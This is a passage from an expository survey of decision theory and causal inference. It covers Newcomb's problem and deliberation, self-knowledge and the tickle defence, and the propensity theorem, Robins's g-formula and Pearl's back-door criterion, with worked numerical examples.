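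| Rounds completed | Probability of taking both | Probability of the million given one box | Probability of the million given both | V(one) | V(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.30 | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.40 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $550,000 | $451,000 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.5004 | 0.4996 | $500,391 | $500,609 |
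| 1,600 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 6,200 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The agent first leans towards taking one box. After ten rounds two-boxing has the higher value, but by so little that she needs nearly 1,600 more rounds to get back to even odds. If she had to act on the current values, she would take one box before the end of the tenth round and both boxes afterwards.

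Huttegger proves that deliberation of this general kind ends with the agent certain that she will two-box. The proof assumes that she follows the update rule, that the correlation fades smoothly and doesn't return, and that nothing else affects her probabilities. The result depends mostly on the fading correlation, which is close to what the tickle defence set out to establish. Huttegger accepts that deliberation doesn't always remove the correlation, but expects it to when the agent acts "with integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. If she thinks that the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover, part of the correlation may survive. Even if hidden factors let the predictor be right only 50.1% of the time, whichever act she chooses, g never falls below 0.002, which is enough for an evidentialist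 to keep to one box.

### When neither act dominates

In the table, the agent ends up giving the million a probability of 0.5 only because the two conditional probabilities approach each other at the same speed. Under other versions of Huttegger's model, she could become sure that the box is empty. The final probability doesn't affect her choice, because two-boxing dominates. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) applies the model to a problem where the final probability does matter.

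Tereza must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, who is good at predicting her choice, is already due in one of the two cities, and she dies if she is there too. Survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1, so the conditional values are

V(stay) = 10 × P(Death in Aleppo | stay)

V(flee) = 9 − 10 × P(Death in Aleppo | flee)

Staying and fleeing have equal value when the probabilities add up to 0.9. If the probabilities approach each other at equal speed, which Khan considers the most plausible version, their sum never changes, so the act with the higher value at the start also has the higher value at the end. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99. These add up to 1, so staying has the higher value. Both probabilities become 0.5, and Tereza ends up certain that she will stay, with values of 5 for staying and 4 for fleeing.

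A causal decision theorist doesn't settle so easily when she deliberates. As she becomes surer of staying, it becomes more probable that Death is in Damascus, so fleeing looks better. The reverse happens as she becomes surer of fleeing. On the account Khan uses for comparison, she ends up with a probability of fleeing slightly below one half. The evidentialist reaches a different result, even though her conditional and interventional values are equal by the end. The two would agree only if her probabilities followed a particular route at a particular speed. In Newcomb's problem the route doesn't matter, because the acts tie when the two probabilities differ by a fixed amount, and any route that removes the difference leaves two-boxing ahead.

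In *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories*, Sobel (1988) had similarly allowed that standard Newcomb conflicts might be impossible for ideal agents who attend to their metatickles, but argued that such agents would still face conflicts in some problems without a dominant act.

### Certainty and the rejected act

An agent who becomes certain of her act violates positivity, because the rejected act then has probability zero. Skyrms points out that the chosen act's conditional and interventional values must agree, because conditioning on something already certain changes nothing. But a decision rule also has to assign a value to the rejected act, which no longer has a conditional value. Its interventional value is still defined, because that uses only the probabilities of the states.

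Self-knowledge can cause this problem before deliberation begins. Skyrms proves that an agent who knows that she will maximise interventional value and how she would break a tie must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, she must therefore give one-boxing a probability of zero from the start, so the two theories can't be compared. In other problems, no agent can have this much self-knowledge. Skyrms describes a mean demon that predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and, if it is right, fines her 50 for one act or 100 for the other. Neither act is ratifiable, because deciding on either makes the other look better.

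One remedy is to allow small slips, or trembles, between decision and act, and Jeffrey's definition of ratifiability relies on them. Trembles keep every act's probability above zero, but the value of the rejected act then depends on what would cause the slip, which is why van Fraassen's example of the prisoners was difficult.

Another remedy, which Huttegger uses for zero probabilities, is to give the rejected act the limit of its conditional value as its probability falls to zero. Skyrms shows that this limit can differ from the act's interventional value. In his example, a nice demon rewards the agent if it has predicted her act correctly, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. The agent is certain that the demon is right, so the conditional values stay at 1 and 2 throughout deliberation. If she settles on the first act, she is sure that the demon predicted it, so switching would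 earn her nothing, yet the limiting value of the second act is still 2.

She can't escape by later coming to doubt the demon. If she gives a wrong prediction zero probability, she will give away a bet that pays if the prediction is wrong. If she then raises that probability, she will pay to buy the bet back and lose money whatever happens. The same argument restricts Huttegger's result. An agent who starts out certain that Newcomb's predictor never errs can't coherently reach independence, because she would have to raise the probability of an error from zero.

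The agent could also stop before she is certain. Both conditional values then exist, but they need not match the interventional ones. An agent who is 99.9% sure of taking both boxes may still think the million nine times as probable given one box as given both. Skyrms notes that this leaves ample room for a spurious correlation, and Huttegger adds that an agent can be thoroughly undecided with no such correlation. Stopping early therefore helps only if whatever could still change her choice is unrelated to the outcome.

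### Whether agents can predict their own acts

Some philosophers reject the premise that an agent assigns probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. The statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory, which is standard in economics, assigns probabilities only to states of the world. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that acts should have none, and Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction. One reason is that an agent who bets on her own act gains a reason to perform it, so the odds she would accept don't measure a belief. Alan Hájek argued the opposite in his 2016 article *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Skyrms's definition of ratifiability needs probabilities for acts, as does evidential decision theory if it defines conditional probabilities as ratios.

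Jeffrey continued to assign probabilities to acts but came to doubt that Newcomb problems are genuine decisions. In the later chapter *Decision*, he argues that in a genuine decision, the probabilities of acts change during deliberation while the probabilities of outcomes given those acts stay fixed. Newcomb problems usually specify how well the act predicts the state and how well the state predicts the act, which together determine the probability of the act. If the million has probability 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, and one-boxing has probability 0.9 given the million, then the agent's probability of one-boxing must be 1/2. Deliberation can't change it unless one of those conditional probabilities also changes.

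Jeffrey's smoking example is similar. Smokers with a harmful gene continue smoking with probability 0.9, and those without it with probability 0.5. Of those with the gene, 20% get cancer, compared with 1% of those without it. A smoker who thinks there is a 30% chance of having the gene puts the risk of cancer at 0.093 given continuing and 0.025 given quitting. Jeffrey suggests that this smoker isn't so much making up their mind as "trying to discover how it is already made up". But if the smoker learns which choice probability is theirs, the risk becomes 0.2 (for 0.9) or 0.01 (for 0.5), whether they continue or quit. Both acts remain possible, but neither provides further evidence about the gene.

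### What a participant in Newcomb's problem may know

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes a limit on self-knowledge part of the definition of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right with probability R, then for either act a, and for everything B that the participant knows,

P(prediction correct | a, B) = R

Here B includes private facts, what the participant knows about the predictor's method, and the state of their deliberation, such as "an initial inclination to take one box". Neal allows small departures from R. On this definition, a participant whose inclinations reveal what the predictor did isn't facing Newcomb's problem.

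Neal then asks whether a predictor without supernatural powers could satisfy the condition. Neal proposes one that sorts people into categories, using facts such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have studied philosophy. It learns how often each category takes one box by putting a sample of people through the problem and giving them faked evidence that its predictions are accurate. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% to a category in which 55% do. The predictor always predicts one-boxing for the smaller category. For the larger, it predicts one-boxing at random 13.9% of the time. It is then right 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two.

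A participant who doesn't know their category satisfies the condition. One-boxing is worth $770,000 to them and two-boxing $231,000. If they learn that they belong to the larger category and know how the predictor treats it, the probability of the million is 0.139 whatever they do, so one-boxing is worth $139,000 and two-boxing $140,000. Neal's predictor therefore has to keep its categories secret, or use traits that people don't know they have, such as gene variants. A participant can know their category and still satisfy the condition if they have little idea how people in it choose, because their own choice is then evidence about the others.

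Neal regards private knowledge, including knowledge of one's own deliberations, as the biggest threat to the condition. In one calculation, a predictor is right 70% of the time overall but can't see a trait that 20% of people have. Participants know whether they have the trait. Those who do should expect the predictor to be right about 56% of the time, and those who don't, about 73%. Both figures are far above the 50.05% at which evidential decision theory starts to recommend taking one box. Neal concedes that only experiments could show whether real participants would satisfy the condition, but argues that it is enough if we can easily imagine them doing so.

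In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published an experiment whose interpretation depends heavily on what the participants believed about the prediction method. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, though no such program existed, and 65% took one box. Ahmed suggested that the participants thought the program detected their initial inclinations, which they already knew. Evidential decision theory would then have implied that they should take both boxes. Neal agrees with that implication but sees little reason to think the participants believed this about the program.

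Neal also considers a lesion that affects how people reason. Its carriers have the same beliefs and desires as everyone else, but it makes them adopt a decision rule that recommends smoking. Eells had excluded this possibility by assuming that a common cause can't affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that people trying to be rational have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for 57 years, so many of them must be using a mistaken rule.

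In that case an evidentialist would pay for a test whose result could not change their choice. In the original smoking example, abstaining has a conditional value of −0.76. Taking the test and then smoking regardless of the result has an average value of −0.4, provided that taking the test isn't itself a sign of the lesion. The evidentialist would therefore pay up to 0.36 for the test and then smoke. Neal considers this clearly irrational, and recommends smoking without the test and taking both boxes from the category-based predictor.

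Participants who choose at random violate Neal's condition. Suppose half of them take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly but can't foresee the random draw. It predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and is right 80% of the time. To someone who doesn't know their group, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. A participant who knows that their own probability of one-boxing is 0.8 can be sure that the million is there, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. The draw still gives each act a positive probability, so both conditional values are defined, and they equal the interventional ones. The participant doesn't need to know what put them in their group. Statisticians generalised this fact in the propensity theorem.

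## Randomisation and sequential ignorability in statistics (from 1974)

The propensity theorem uses a framework in which each person has a potential outcome for every action they could take, including the ones they don't. Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923, and Rubin used them in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974) to explain what randomisation contributes to a study. Let R(a) be the outcome a person would have under action a. The effect of smoking on one person is then the difference between R(smoke) and R(abstain).

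Nobody can observe the same unit's outcomes under two alternative treatments at the same time. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course can't spend the same year on the standard one. The problem is easy to overlook with a light switch, because one can try both positions within seconds. But comparing the two positions shows the switch's effect only if the light would otherwise have stayed as it was, and there is reason to doubt that if the light has been flickering all evening.

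Statisticians usually settle for a population average. E[R(a)] is the average outcome if everyone did a, so it is another way of writing the interventional value.

### Why randomisation makes the two values equal

The argument needs two assumptions. Consistency means that a person who does a gets the outcome R(a), so that R = R(a) whenever A = a. Sjölander points out that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper relied on the same principle in 1978, when they held that if I actually do a, the closest world in which I do a is the actual one. Randomisation means that the action is independent of the potential outcomes, as it is when a coin toss decides. Then

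E[R | A=a] = E[R(a) | A=a] = E[R(a)] = E[R | do(A=a)]

The first step uses consistency and the second uses randomisation.

In the original smoking example, 27.5% of the people who chose to smoke got cancer. If a coin flip had determined whether each of the 1,000 people smoked, about 500 would have smoked, 100 with the lesion and 400 without. Of these smokers, 50 + 20 = 70 would have got cancer, a rate of 14%, which is the interventional value.

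Consistency also requires that there be only one version of each action and that one person's action not affect another person's outcome. The second condition fails if, for example, patients compete for the same resources.

### Ignorability

Most records come from people who made their own choices. Rubin (1978), in *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects*, called the process that assigns treatments ignorable if it is a known probabilistic function of recorded values. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, used a stronger condition. Let X be the facts recorded about a person before the action, and let ⟂ mean "is independent of". For two actions, 1 and 0, strong ignorability requires that

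{R(1), R(0)} ⟂ A | X and 0 < P(A=1 | X=x) < 1 for every x

The second part is positivity. The first says that among people with the same recorded facts, those who took the action would have fared no differently, on average, from those who didn't, had they all done the same thing. The derivation is the previous one with X added:

E[R | A=a, X=x] = E[R(a) | A=a, X=x] = E[R(a) | X=x] = E[R | do(A=a), X=x]

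Positivity ensures that the first expression is defined. The value for the whole population is the average over x, weighted by P(x), as with the lesion groups in the smoking example.

The tickle defence fits this pattern, with the agent's motives as X. It assumes that the lesion influences the act only through those motives, so the act is ignorable once the agent knows them.

### The propensity theorem

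X may contain dozens of facts, and few people will match on all of them. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that matching on a single number is enough, the propensity e(x) = P(A=1 | X=x). If the action is strongly ignorable given X, it is also strongly ignorable given e(X) alone.

To prove this, consider people who share a propensity e but may differ in X. The probability that such a person takes the action, given their potential outcomes, is

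P(A=1 | R(1), R(0), e) = E[ P(A=1 | R(1), R(0), X) | R(1), R(0), e ] = E[ e(X) | R(1), R(0), e ] = e

The first step averages over the possible values of X. The second uses ignorability, which lets us drop the potential outcomes from the inner probability. The third holds because everyone in the group has the same propensity. So the probability of the action is e whatever the potential outcomes are, which makes the two independent, and therefore

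E[R | A=a, e] = E[R | do(A=a), e]

A summary of X coarser than the propensity score is not sufficient in general. If it groups people with propensities of 0.2 and 0.8 together, then taking the action is evidence that a person has the 0.8 propensity, and also has whatever other traits distinguish those people.

Rosenbaum and Rubin tried the method on 1,515 patients with coronary artery disease, of whom 590 had bypass surgery and the rest had drug therapy. They estimated each patient's propensity for surgery from earlier measurements and divided the patients into five equal groups by propensity. Surgery patients made up 234 of the 303 in the highest group and 26 of the 303 in the lowest. Before the division, surgery and drug patients differed widely on 74 recorded measurements, with a median F statistic (a measure of the difference between group averages) of 10.9. Within the five groups the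 median fell to 0.2, which is better balance than would be expected from random assignment. The comparison doesn't show whether the patients were also balanced on traits the doctors noticed but didn't record.

### An agent that knows only its chance of smoking

In the tickle version of the smoking example, people who feel the craving smoke with probability 0.875, and those who don't feel it smoke with probability 0.125. Suppose an agent can't identify the craving, or doesn't realise that it matters, but knows that their own chance of smoking is 0.875. Their risk of cancer is 0.362 whether they smoke or abstain, just as it is for someone who has recognised the craving. For an agent who knows that their chance of smoking is 0.125, the risk is 0.062 either way.

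Each chance corresponds to one state of the craving here, so the agent could work out which state they were in, but the theorem doesn't depend on that. Suppose another 1,040 people without the craving smoke with probability 0.875 to keep their friends company, and 5% of them get cancer whether or not they smoke. Someone with a chance of 0.875 can no longer tell whether they have the craving. The 1,040 people with the craving and the 1,040 in the new group each include 910 who smoke and 130 who abstain. Among these 2,080 people, half of the smokers and half of the abstainers therefore have the craving, and the risk of cancer is 0.206 for both.

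The probability must be the actual probability of the choice, given everything that influenced the choice and also bears on the outcome. An accurate forecast of one's own behaviour may differ from this. In the earlier example of imperfect introspection, 1,424 people judge that they have the craving, and 802 of them smoke. Someone in this group who puts their chance of smoking at 0.563 is perfectly calibrated, but their choice is still evidence about their risk, because the group mixes people whose actual chances of smoking are 0.875 and 0.125.

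The same mistake is possible when a lesion also directly raises the chance of smoking. About 93% of people with the craving smoke, but the relevant chances are 0.95 for those with the lesion and 0.875 for those without it. An agent who knew their chance was 0.95 would also know they had the lesion.

Given that probability, whatever settles the choice must also be unrelated to the outcome, as a coin toss would be. The probability must still be strictly between 0 and 1 at the moment of choice, after any changes of inclination during deliberation. If an agent learns that their chance of smoking is 0.875, calculates that smoking is better and therefore smokes, their chance has become 1. They can still use the figure of 0.362 for both acts, but it has to come from people who had some chance of choosing either act.

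### Choices in sequence

James Robins trained as a physician and helped to found an occupational health clinic at Yale. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) recounts that he testified in compensation cases, where he had to say whether chemicals at work had more probably than not caused a worker's illness or death. He found that the biostatistics of the time excluded this question. Workers' exposure also raised a difficulty that doesn't arise with a single choice. Sick employees tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, but earlier exposure may have made them sick. Their health is thus both an effect of earlier exposure and a cause of later exposure.

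A two-step example shows the problem. Suppose 1,000 people take a first action, A₁ = 1, after which 30% of them are in a bad state and the rest are in a good state. People in the bad state take a second action, A₂ = 1, with probability 0.9, and those in the good state take it with probability 0.1. Harm follows with probability 0.6 in the bad state and 0.1 in the good state, regardless of the second action.

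| State after the first action | Take the second action | of whom harmed | Don't take it | of whom harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (300 people) | 270 | 162 | 30 | 18 |
| Good (700 people) | 70 | 7 | 630 | 63 |
| Everyone (1,000 people) | 340 | 169 | 660 | 81 |

Among people who took both actions, the rate of harm is 169/340, or 0.497. Among those who took only the first, it is 81/660, or 0.123. The second action seems to quadruple the risk, although it has no effect. If an intervention made all 1,000 people take both actions, 300 would still be in the bad state and 180 + 70 = 250 would come to harm, so the interventional value is 0.25.

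Robins's solution, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), was to treat such records as if they came from a trial that randomised each step. Let S be the state between the two actions, and R(a₁, a₂) the outcome under a given pair of actions. Sequential ignorability requires that

{R(a₁, a₂), S(a₁)} ⟂ A₁

R(a₁, a₂) ⟂ A₂ | A₁=a₁, S=s

The second action may depend on the first action and the state, but given those, it must carry no further information about how the person would fare. Richardson and Rotnitzky say that Robins viewed such a study as five trials in one. The first trial assigns A₁, and then a separate small trial assigns A₂ within each of the four combinations of first action and state.

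Together with consistency and positivity, these conditions give the g-formula:

E[R | do(a₁, a₂)] = Σₛ P(s | a₁) × E[R | a₁, s, a₂]

The proof starts from the right-hand side. Consistency lets us replace R with R(a₁, a₂), and the second condition lets us drop the conditioning on a₂. Summing over s then leaves E[R(a₁, a₂) | a₁], and the first condition lets us drop the conditioning on a₁ as well.

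In the example, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. The conditional value averages the same rates of harm, 0.6 and 0.1, but weights them by P(s | a₁, a₂), which is 0.794 for the bad state and 0.206 for the good one, giving 0.497. The correct weights are conditioned on the first action, because it affects the state, but not on the second, which is only evidence of the state.

The second action can also follow a rule, such as "act only in the bad state". Gill and Robins (2001), in *Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Data*, describe the calculation as a simulation. One fixes the first action, draws a state from those that followed that action in the data, uses the rule to choose the second action, and draws an outcome from those observed in people with that history. Positivity then requires only that, for every history that could arise under the rule, some people with that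 history took the action it prescribes.

### Why ordinary adjustment fails

Before 1986, researchers usually handled a confounder by comparing people who had the same value of it. This works for the second action in the example but not for the first. Suppose the share of people who end up in the bad state after skipping the first action rises from 30% to 60%, and the other probabilities stay the same. The first action then prevents harm by keeping people out of the bad state. Here are three ways to estimate its benefit among people who all take the second action.

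| Method | Harm with the first action | Harm without it | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the state | 0.497 | 0.566 | 0.069 |
| Compare people in the same state | 0.6 (bad), 0.1 (good) | 0.6 (bad), 0.1 (good) | 0 |
| g-formula | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Ignoring the state leaves the second action confounded, but comparing only people in the same state removes the benefit the first action has through changing that state. Robins warned in 1986 that standard analyses may underestimate an effect whether or not they adjust for such a factor. When he reanalysed deaths among copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, he found that arsenic increased both lung cancer deaths and deaths overall, which the standard methods had missed.

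Adjustment can also make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. Richardson and Rotnitzky discuss patients with HIV who may receive a drug at two points, with their CD4 count, a measure of one type of immune cell, taken in between. Suppose that neither dose affects survival. Half of the patients have strong immune systems, which nobody records, and 90% of them survive, compared with 50% of the rest. The CD4 count is high if the patient had the first dose or has a strong immune system. Among patients with high counts, 70% of those who had the first dose survive, compared with 90% of those who didn't, because without the dose only patients with strong immune systems have high counts. This comparison makes the drug appear harmful, but the g-formula gives 70% survival with or without the first dose.

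The state of the patient's immune system, which is not recorded, affects both the CD4 count and survival, but sequential ignorability still holds as long as the doctors base treatment only on the count.

Extra information can make an act evidence about an outcome it does not influence. Suppose one coin determines an agent's act and another determines the outcome, so the act is no evidence about the outcome. If someone who has seen both coins truthfully tells the agent that they match, the act then reveals the outcome completely but still does not influence it. *Sharp bounds for population and principal effects under latent sequential ignorability* (2026) makes the corresponding point about sequences of treatments. Its alternative to ordinary sequential ignorability lets the second treatment depend on how a patient's intermediate state would respond to each possible first treatment, though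 the data show only one of these responses. In general, neither condition implies the other, because conditioning on an additional unobserved variable can destroy independence as well as create it.

### Why the data cannot test the assumption

If the records in the two-step example had left out the state, only the bottom row of the table would remain. As in the smoking example, that row can't show whether the action causes the harm, and more data would only make its figures more precise. If all 1,000 had taken the second action, the 340 who actually took it would have had the same 169 cases, and the other 660 could have had any number from 0 to 660. Without further assumptions, the interventional value could be anywhere from 0.169 to 0.829.

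Recording more variables leaves less room for error, but the assumption still can't be tested from the recorded data. Gill and Robins proved that consistency and sequential ignorability place no restriction on the distribution of those data. For any records, their proof constructs an imaginary population that matches them. At each history, it takes the distribution of outcomes among the people who did a and uses it for everyone's R(a), including people who did something else. It then draws each action independently of R(a), with the frequency found in the records. This population satisfies both assumptions and would produce the same data as the real one, because the two differ only in outcomes that nobody observes.

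Gill and Robins welcomed the result because it means that reasoning about potential outcomes never adds a hidden assumption about the data. It also means that support for ignorability has to come from knowing how people made their choices. Positivity, however, can be checked with a large enough dataset, because it concerns only whether people took each action in each situation.

### What sequential randomisation guarantees

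The best way to know how choices were made is to make them with a random device. In a micro-randomised trial, a phone app repeatedly randomises whether to send a participant a message. One such trial tested Drink Less, an app designed to reduce harmful drinking, by comparing several wordings of a reminder with no reminder. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, note that the known probabilities guarantee both positivity and sequential ignorability. The app may use everything in a participant's recorded history to set the probabilities, since the draw depends on nothing else. The app never sends a message when a participant is unavailable, so the analysis leaves those moments out.

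Consistency fails if one person's reminder changes a friend's drinking, however carefully the app randomised. Simple comparisons can also mislead under this design. *Treatment Effect Learning Under Sequential Randomization* (2025) describes how online experiments that assign treatments in sequence have the same problems as the previous examples when analysts mishandle intermediate outcomes, and recommends the g-formula.

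An investigator with observational data hopes to have recorded enough to imitate such a trial. If so, Richardson and Rotnitzky write, the only remaining difference is that the investigator must estimate the choice probabilities, which a trial's designer knows. Whether the probabilities are known or estimated, one can use them to weight the records instead of using the g-formula, as Robins, Hernan and Brumback proposed in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2000).

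A trial also loses some information because it overrides the choices people would have made. For a single choice, ordinary records can fill the gap. Suppose a trial shows that 14% of people would get cancer if everyone smoked, and records show that 32% of people smoke by choice, with a cancer rate of 27.5%. If the people who choose not to smoke were made to smoke, their cancer rate would then be (0.14 − 0.32 × 0.275)/0.68, or about 0.076. Their rate is the same when they don't smoke, so smoking would do them no harm. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) shows that this method generally fails after the first step, because the trial has already overridden the participants' earlier choices and there is no record of what each of them would have gone on to choose.

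## Causal graphs and the exchange of observation for intervention (from 1993)

Ignorability is hard to judge directly because it concerns outcomes that nobody observes. Causal graphs make the judgement easier. An investigator draws a graph of which variables directly affect which, and a mechanical test on the graph then shows whether observing an action gives the same value as intervening on it. The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines published a theory of interventions in such graphs in 1993, and Pearl published a similar one in the same year. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) sets out the theory at length and treats one of its tests as equivalent to Rosenbaum and Rubin's ignorability condition. A graph's assumptions lie mainly in its missing arrows, since leaving one out means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on another.

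### Blocked paths

A path is any series of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on the path is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it. A set of observed variables X blocks a path if either of these is true:

- the path contains a non-collider that belongs to X
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything it affects belongs to X

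X d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. The two variables are then independent given X, if the graph includes their common causes.

In the smoking example, the path from smoking to cancer runs back through the lesion, which is not a collider, so observing the lesion blocks the path. Observing a collider opens a path instead. In the earlier example of the two coins, the report that they match is a collider because it depends on both, so hearing it makes each coin evidence about the other.

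### Rule 2

A causal graph splits the joint probability of all its variables into one factor per variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of variable i. Intervening on the action removes the action's own factor and leaves the rest alone. For any combination of values v that includes the action a,

P(v | do(a)) = P(v) / P(a | pa)

This is the truncated factorisation. In the smoking example, the probability of having the lesion, smoking and getting cancer is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. If everyone had to smoke, that probability would be 0.08/0.8 = 0.1, which matches the 100 cases in 1,000 found earlier. Dividing by P(a | pa) is the same as weighting each person by the inverse of their propensity. Pearl traces the idea of "wiping out" an equation to the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold in 1960, and notes that the formula also follows from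 Robins's g-formula.

Pearl's rule 2 gives a condition for exchanging an observed action for an intervention:

P(y | do(a), x) = P(y | a, x) if X d-separates A from Y after one deletes every arrow leaving A

The deleted arrows carry the effects of the action, which are the same whether one observes it or sets it. The remaining paths from A, called back-door paths, all start with an arrow pointing into A. They carry what one learns about the action's causes by observing it.

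Adding a switch to the graph, with an arrow into A, shows why the rule works. The switch is either idle, so that A depends on its usual causes, or it sets A to a chosen value. The two sides of the equation agree if, given a and x, the position of the switch is no evidence about Y. Any path from the switch to Y must pass through A. If the path leaves A along an outgoing arrow, A is an observed non-collider and blocks it. If it leaves through the back door, A is an observed collider and leaves the path open, so X has to block it somewhere else, which is the condition in the rule.

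It follows that observing every direct cause of the action is enough. Let X contain all of these causes, and possibly other variables. Once the arrows leaving A are deleted, every path from A to Y begins with an arrow into A from one of its direct causes. That cause is in X, and it is not a collider on the path because one of its arrows points away from it. X therefore blocks every path, and rule 2 applies. Schulte and Poupart state this result as a lemma and use it in their account of reinforcement learning.

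The truncated factorisation gives the same result by algebra. If x includes the direct causes, then

P(y | do(a), x) = [P(y, a, x) / P(a | pa)] / [P(a, x) / P(a | pa)] = P(y | a, x)

The factor cancels because it has the same value for everyone who matches x. This requires positivity, since canceling the factor means dividing by it, and it can't be zero. The factor also cancels if one knows only its value and not the causes behind it, which is another way to prove the propensity theorem.

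### Managing without the direct causes

Observing all the direct causes of an action is sufficient but not necessary for the two values to agree. In the tickle version of the smoking example, the tickle is the only direct cause of smoking. The two values still agree for someone who knows whether they have the lesion but not whether they have the tickle, because half of the people with the lesion get cancer whether or not they smoke.

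Pearl's back-door criterion covers such cases. A set of variables Z satisfies it if Z contains no effects of the action and blocks every back-door path from the action to the outcome. Observing the action and intervening on it then give the same value within each level of Z, and averaging over Z gives the value under intervention for the whole population, as with the lesion groups.

In one of Pearl's graphs, the action has two direct causes, B and C, and C also affects the outcome. One background variable influences both B and C, and another influences both C and D, where D is a further cause of the outcome. Observing B and C is enough, as the proof above requires. Observing C and D is also enough, even without B. Observing C alone is not enough, even though C is a confounder, because C is a common effect of the two background variables. Observing it therefore opens a path from the action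 through B, the two background variables and D to the outcome.

Sometimes one can calculate the interventional value even though no observed set satisfies the criterion. Pearl considers a version of the smoking case in which smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and a hidden gene affects smoking and cancer but not tar. The "front-door" formula for this case is

P(cancer | do(a)) = Σₜ P(t | a) × Σₐ′ P(cancer | a′, t) × P(a′)

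Here t is the level of tar, and a′ ranges over smoking and abstaining. Suppose the original example also includes tar, which is harmless and present in some smokers and some abstainers. At either level of tar, the inner sum is 0.275 × 0.32 + 0.076 × 0.68 = 0.14, so the risk of cancer is 0.14 whether we make people smoke or make them abstain. The calculation does not use the lesion or anyone's propensity to smoke, but it assumes that smoking affects cancer only through tar and that nothing hidden affects both tar and either smoking or cancer.

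### When an extra observation breaks the equality

Extra information can also make two equal values differ, because observing a collider opens a path. Suppose that one hidden variable affects the action, another affects the outcome, and both affect a third variable, T, which influences neither the action nor the outcome. The only back-door path runs through the collider T, so the conditional and interventional values agree when T is unknown but may differ once T is observed.

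Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* (2021) turns this structure into a new kind of Newcomb problem. On Muggsy's planet, one genetic condition makes people more likely to smoke and another makes them more likely to get lung cancer. Each also makes people short. Muggsy knows that he is short but not which condition he has. He would find smoking unpleasant, and smoking doesn't cause cancer.

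Suppose each condition affects 20% of people, independently of the other, and people are short if they have at least one. As in the original example, 80% of people with the smoking gene smoke, compared with 20% of the rest, and 50% of those with the cancer gene get cancer, compared with 5% of the rest. In a population of 2,500, the figures are as follows.

| | Smokers | of whom get cancer | Abstainers | of whom get cancer |
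|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (900 people) | 480 | 96 | 420 | 174 |
| Tall (1,600 people) | 320 | 16 | 1,280 | 64 |
| Everyone (2,500 people) | 800 | 112 | 1,700 | 238 |

In the whole population, 14% of both smokers and non-smokers get cancer, so smoking is no evidence about cancer. Among short people, 20% of smokers get cancer, compared with 41% of non-smokers. A short person who smokes probably has the smoking gene, which explains their height, so there is less reason to suspect that they also have the cancer gene. If smoking were assigned by intervention, 30% of short people would get cancer whether or not they smoked.

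Let smoking be worth −1 to Muggsy and cancer −10. If he didn't know his height, the conditional and interventional values would both be −2.4 for smoking and −1.4 for abstaining. Once he knows that he is short, the conditional values are −3 for smoking and about −4.1 for abstaining, so an evidentialist Muggsy smokes even though he dislikes it. The interventional values are −4 for smoking and −3 for abstaining, so a causal theorist still abstains. An evidentialist Muggsy can't ignore his height, because evidential decision theory requires him to use all of his evidence.

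The kind of knowledge an agent has about itself therefore matters more than the amount. The tickle defence works only if the agent knows the causes of its choice, or at least enough of them to block the back-door paths. Any other fact about the agent, such as its height, its family history or its being in a particular hospital, may create a correlation where there was none. An agent who knows some of these other facts can be in a worse position than one who knows nothing about itself.

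Knowing the causes of his choice also keeps the other facts Muggsy knows, such as his height, from making his risk of cancer depend on whether he smokes. If he learns that he has the smoking gene, his risk is 0.14 whether or not he smokes, and if he learns that he lacks it, his risk is 0.5 either way. His height still affects both figures.

People may not be good at knowing what causes their own actions. Bareinboim and colleagues cite neuroscience suggesting that unconscious activity can shape a decision several seconds before the person is aware of deciding, and conclude that people have difficulty measuring everything that influences their behaviour. The back-door criterion makes the task easier, because an unconscious influence matters only if it lies on an open path to the outcome. But an agent that doesn't know what causes its actions may also not know which of those causes lie on such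 a path.

### Treating the choice as an intervention

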